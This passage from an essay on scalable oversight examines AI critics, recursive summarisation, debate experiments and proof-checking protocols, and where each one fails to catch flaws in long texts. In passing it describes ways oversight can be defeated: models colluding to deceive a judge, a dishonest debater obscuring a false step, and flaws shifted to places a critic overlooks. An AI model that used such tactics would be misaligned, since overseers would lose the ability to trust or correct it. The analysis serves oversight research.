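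These results favour critics that show evidence and leave the verdict to the person. With a long document, though, the critic still influences what the person reads by choosing which evidence to show. In the study by Jain and colleagues, people checked single sentences and could search the web themselves. But someone given three passages from a 400-page report may have no practical way to find another that matters.

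### The cost of checking absence claims

When a critic wrongly reports that something is missing from a paper, checking the report takes up time the critic was supposed to save. Suppose an editor saves two hours by not reading a paper closely, but needs 30 minutes to search it for each item the critic reports as missing. Four false reports cancel the saving, even if the editor catches all four.

Trębacz and colleagues use a formula to decide whether a comment is worth making. Its value is

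P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a correct comment saves 60 minutes and a false alarm wastes 10 minutes beyond the time spent checking it. A comment that points to a faulty line might be right 90% of the time and take five minutes to check, so it would save an average of 54 − 5 − 1 = 48 minutes. A claim that something is missing, if it is right half the time and takes 30 minutes to check, would lose an average of five minutes (30 − 30 − 5 = −5).

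A critic that follows this rule will make the first comment and leave out the second. People will waste less time on false claims that something is missing, but they will also hear about fewer real omissions. If they take the critic's silence to mean that nothing is missing, the gain in precision makes oversight less safe. Failing to report a serious omission does much more harm, so under the formula the critic should report one even when it is less likely to be real, provided the critic can judge how serious it is.

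A programmer who looks only for comments could also mistake a failed review for one that found no problems. When Anthropic's code reviewer crashes or runs out of time, the failure appears in the title of the result, according to Anthropic. But the result's overall status is "neutral", the same as for a completed review, and it never blocks the change.

### Better than the human alternative

One could reply that a critic doesn't have to read everything as long as it does better than the people who would otherwise do the work, and people often skim. Anthropic introduced its code reviewer partly because customers said many pull requests got only a quick look. According to Clinton, the company's current automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had reached users despite the checks in place at the time, so catching a third would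 have been an improvement.

The reply is strongest when the critic adds to human review, or when the alternative is no review at all. It is weaker when the critic replaces people who catch different problems. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT-4 suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as human reviewers on 240 pull requests, but found only 10% of the issues they had raised. Replacing the reviewers with ChatGPT would therefore have lost most of what they contributed. The 10% figure doesn't measure overall quality, because it leaves out any real problems that ChatGPT found and the reviewers missed.

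Average recall isn't enough to determine whether a replacement is safe. The critic described earlier catches 90% of flaws in the main text and 10% in the supplement. On the earlier test, it catches 60% of flaws overall, more than people who catch 50% everywhere. But if more than half of the real flaws are in the supplement, the people catch more. A developer who trains a model against the critic may shift most of the flaws into the supplement, even if the critic was better when the developer chose it.

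Tufano and colleagues found that reviewers vary more in where they look when they work without an AI review. If thousands of organisations use one critic, a flaw it consistently misses may pass every review, whereas different people would have some chance of finding it. Replacing human review therefore requires evidence that the critic does at least as well as people at finding the serious flaws in real work, wherever they occur. That evidence has to come from the current model's outputs, because training after the test can change where the flaws occur.

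Keeping some independent human checks is one way to find flaws that an AI critic didn't comment on. At Anthropic, according to Clinton, people review a sample of the changes that AI reviewers have approved, with more checks on riskier code. New AI reviewers also need human approval for their comments until people trust them, and the security team tries to get malicious changes past them. The sample can reveal flaws the critic missed only if people read the whole change themselves instead of starting from the critic's account of it.

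## Oversight schemes in which no one reads everything

Some oversight schemes don't require any one person or model to read the whole text. One splits the text and has separate readers judge the parts. Another has two models argue, so a judge needs to read only the passages they dispute. Whether these schemes are safe depends on the kind of flaw and who is looking for it.

### Summarising books in pieces

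Decomposition means splitting a task into smaller ones that people can check. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used it to train GPT-3 models to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. Because the models' context window held only 2,048 tokens, a program cut each book into chunks and the model summarised each one. The program then joined the summaries, usually 10 to 13 at a time, and the model summarised each group. This was repeated until one summary covered the whole book.

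People trained the model by comparing pairs of summaries. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received, which at the higher levels was a set of summaries. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting the same data from people who had read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much per item.

Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated its summaries from 1 to 7. The best model scored 6 on just over 5% of its summaries and 5 on just over 15%, but its average was well below that of human-written summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step. This makes sense because a person checking a higher-level summary can approve one that faithfully repeats an error from the level below.

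Some errors are hard to spot even at the lowest level, where the model summarizes passages of the book itself. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand, and the model's summary described a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request was for a dance, but a person who had only the passage would have had little reason to object. The summaries of earlier passages that the model also received apparently didn't help.

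Many current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to split it into parts. But people can't read everything that models read, so supervising the models is still difficult.

### Contradictions between sound parts

Decomposition, like the review tools that judge chunks separately, can miss a contradiction between two parts that are each sound on their own. For example, a report might state on page 12 that a trial enrolled 400 patients, then start its analysis on page 80 with 380 without explaining the difference.

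A higher-level summary might bring the two numbers together, but only if the summaries below it keep both. If each summary keeps a given detail half the time, and each page's number must pass through two rounds of summarising before the two can appear together, both remain in only 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of cases.

Comparing every pair of parts avoids this loss but takes much more work. A text with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 parts give 4,950. If each part has 1,000 tokens, the critics have to process 9.9 million tokens to check a text of 100,000, because each part appears in 99 pairs. A critic that wrongly reports a contradiction in 1% of pairs would raise about 50 false alarms. Comparing pairs would also miss a contradiction that shows only when three parts are read together, such as a total in one part that doesn't match the subgroup figures in two others. There are 161,700 ways to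 choose three parts out of 100.

It takes less work to extract all the sample sizes, dates and definitions and compare only those. But this method can find contradictions only between the kinds of facts someone thought to extract.

### The argument for debate

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. A model's opponent chooses what the judge reads. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this form of oversight in 2018, according to *How to Avoid Debate* (2026).

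*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. One model writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step to defend it. The second disputes a step that uses a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. The judge then only has to check which version is in use, without reading the rest of the code.

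For this to work, four things have to be true:

1. The debater arguing against the flawed work has found the passage that shows the flaw.
2. That debater gains by pointing it out.
3. The judge can check the passage against the source.
4. The judge reaches the right verdict despite the other side's reply.

The first premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because only one of the two debaters, the one arguing against the work, has a reason to reveal its flaws. If that debater finds only 10% of the flaws in a paper's supplement, as the critic did in the earlier illustration, debate can expose at most 10% of them.

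The second premise assumes that the debaters really oppose each other. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced models might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Experiments with a hidden story

Most tests of debate with hidden text use QuALITY, a collection of difficult multiple-choice questions about long texts, mainly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. The debaters can read the story, but the judge sees little or none of it.

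The first results were negative. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 human judges had 90 seconds per question. They could look at the story, and some also received excerpts or written arguments for both answers. The excerpts raised accuracy, but adding the arguments did not raise it further.

A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments and gave judges five minutes. Judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts, and about 72% of the time when they also had the arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant. These judges could search the story themselves, so the experiments don't show how much debate would help someone who can't search it.

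In two later studies, the judges saw only the quotations from the story that the debaters chose and a program verified. Both studies compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer that is wrong half the time.

| Debaters and judges | Judge without help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People debating, people judging (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023) | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
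| GPT-4 debating, people judging (same study) | Not tested | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debating, people judging (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo debating, models judging (same study) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges saw only 3.5% of the story on average. Single advisers revealed more, 5.8%, so the advantage of debate didn't come from showing the judge more text. The researchers suggest that a claim becomes more believable when the opponent can't refute it. This is reasonable if the opponent knows the story well, but if they skipped the relevant page, their failure to object is very weak evidence for the claim.

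The debaters often failed to use the evidence available to them. In 46% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had left out important evidence, and in 38% the judge had missed a clear argument, though these percentages are rough because there were only about 25 wrong verdicts. Khan and colleagues also found that human judges in debates erred most often because the case for the correct answer was weak, usually due to poorly chosen quotations. The stories were only about 7,000 tokens long, so the first premise can fail even when the debaters can easily take in the whole text.

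Khan and colleagues got better results with GPT-4-Turbo partly by having it write 16 versions of each argument and selecting the most persuasive. This selection made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate with a single adviser. The researchers warn that their results depend on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a different story that supports the wrong answer, and the judge couldn't tell.

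### Debate compared with reading the text

A single adviser that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline for debate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with a judge model that answers alone, using nine kinds of task. When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, debate beat the judge's unaided answers, but not the answers of a judge that had read the article. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate helped little or not at all. Khan and colleagues found that a model judge with the whole story was right 92.5% of the time, compared with 76% after a debate. If the judge can read the text, giving it the text is usually better than using debate.

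Some of debate's advantage may also come simply from hearing both sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges answered 65.7% of the harder questions correctly after a debate and 56.7% after hearing one adviser. They answered 62.0% correctly after hearing two advisers who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other, so more than half of the gain didn't require rebuttal. In ordinary use, people hear only one side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge with a single adviser.

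Recent results depend strongly on the judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found the difference its title describes, but notes that its stronger and weaker commercial models were close in ability and that no subject experts had verified its test statements. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested an alternative in which two models work through their disagreement together. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% but lowered those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped on tasks with verifiable answers. Its judges could see both the problem and the proposed answer, so the result is evidence about differences in ability more than about hidden text.

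### Proofs that a verifier can check at a few places

In computer science, Sudan (2009) explains in *Probabilistically checkable proofs* that a verifier can expose an error in a long proof by reading a few symbols at random, if the proof has the right format. A random check of an ordinary proof would almost certainly miss one bad line, so the format has to spread the effect of any error widely.

A simple code shows how this is possible. Suppose a proof is a string of bits (zeros and ones), and each rule it must obey requires a certain set of bits to have an even sum. The prover writes a table listing whether the sum of each possible set of bits is even or odd. For a three-bit proof, the table has eight entries, and changing one bit of the proof changes four of them.

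The verifier picks a random subset of the rules and adds them together. This gives one combined rule about one set of bits, which the verifier can check by looking up a single entry. If the proof breaks even one rule, the combined rule fails for half of all possible subsets, so ten checks miss the error only about once in a thousand times, whether the proof has a hundred rules or a million. The verifier also has to compare a few entries with each other to check that the prover filled in the table consistently.

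This table doubles in size with every extra bit, so it is useless for long proofs. More compact codes avoid this and can also handle the more complicated rules that real proofs need.

Errors in ordinary prose don't spread in this way. If one sentence in a report of 10,000 sentences is wrong, the error may leave the other 9,999 unchanged. Someone who reads 30 sentences at random has a 0.3% chance of finding it.

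Rewriting the report in a better format isn't an option either, because the method needs precise rules for what counts as an error. Whether a contract clause is fair or a study has a serious flaw depends on human judgement, which no one can write as a formula. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the main theorems about such proofs are false when the rules depend on a black box, a source of answers whose workings the verifier can't inspect.

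### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras use an opponent to find errors in an argument. One debater writes out its whole argument in steps that a person could check. The opponent reads it and names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Every step of a sound argument will pass this check, and an honest opponent can name a step that fails if the argument is unsound.

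The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. An honest debater also needs only a manageable amount of computing, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. The scheme is called "doubly efficient" because both the debaters and the judge can do their work in a reasonable time. *How to Avoid Debate* develops a related method that needs only one model.

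People often disagree about a step, so the method can also use probabilities. Suppose a model reviews the research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study because it estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, human raters examine that study. The first model wins if the share of raters who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

The number of judgements can be large even though it is fixed. It rises with the square of K, which measures how much small changes in individual judgements can affect the final answer. With K = 1, the published protocol would require about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Its constants serve to prove a theorem, and a practical version could probably use far fewer judgements.

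The method also assumes that a complete argument exists in a form people could check, that both debaters can predict human judgements accurately, and that those judgements are right. The opponent has to check every step, so only the human judge can skip most of the text. After training, no person takes part, and the system accepts an answer unless the opponent objects, so it will accept a flawed answer if the opponent misses the flaw.

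### Prover–estimator debate

Writing out every step can take a great deal of work. Debaters could instead expand only the part in dispute, as in the code-review example, but a dishonest debater can exploit this by splitting an argument so that nobody can find the false part. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that at least one of those ten claims is false. But finding out which one could take an impractical amount of computing, so the opponent can't point to the false one.

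Prover–estimator debate, proposed in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changes the opponent's task. The prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and its opponent, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. The prover's reward depends on the size of the error it correctly identifies. In the prime-number example, if exactly one range contains a factor, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance of containing it. A prover that doesn't know where the factor is can't gain much by challenging any of these probabilities.

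The theorem guarantees that an estimator can win on average against false arguments while using computing power comparable to the prover's. For the prover to win with a true argument, it must be able to answer every smaller claim correctly, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. For example, if two-thirds of studies support a drug, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before support fell to half.

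When the prover can't find a stable argument, the method rejects the claim even if it is true. This is a safe way to fail, but it could exclude a lot of useful work. A long proof in which every step has to hold is much less stable than a conclusion that rests on many studies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected their definition of stability in July 2026, after finding an error in the original theorem. Their result is theoretical, and we don't yet know whether trained language models would behave like the estimator in the proof.

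### When partial reading is harmless

A judge can safely leave most of a text unread if a capable opponent has checked all of it, including how the parts fit together, and has good reason to report any flaw. The judge must also be able to confirm a reported flaw by reading only a small amount of verified text. These conditions fail in three kinds of cases.

The first is an omission, because the opponent has no passage to show the judge. Debate helps once someone has raised the objection. If the opponent claims that a paper has no control experiment, the judge can ask the other debater to quote one and draw a conclusion if it can't. This should also expose many false claims that something is missing. In the air-quality review, a debater defending the paper could have answered the objection by quoting Equation 5. But the opponent first has to think of what is missing, which models often fail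 to do. A defender that has overlooked the relevant passage will also lose an argument it should win.

A flaw can also be spread over many passages that are each acceptable. Suppose a paper makes 20 defensible choices about its data, and all of them favour its conclusion. A judge who examines any one choice will find nothing wrong. To show the pattern, the opponent has to present most of the 20 along with the alternatives, and each debater in Khan and colleagues' experiment had only 450 words in total. Splitting the paper among critics doesn't help, since each critic would approve its own part. Wu and colleagues describe a similar problem in novels, where the signs of growing resentment between two characters may each be too minor to appear in a chapter summary.

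Both debaters may overlook the same part, especially if they run on the same model. If neither opens an appendix, neither will point out a flaw in it. Testers could use logs and planted errors to look for such gaps before they treat an opponent's silence as evidence that a part has no flaws.
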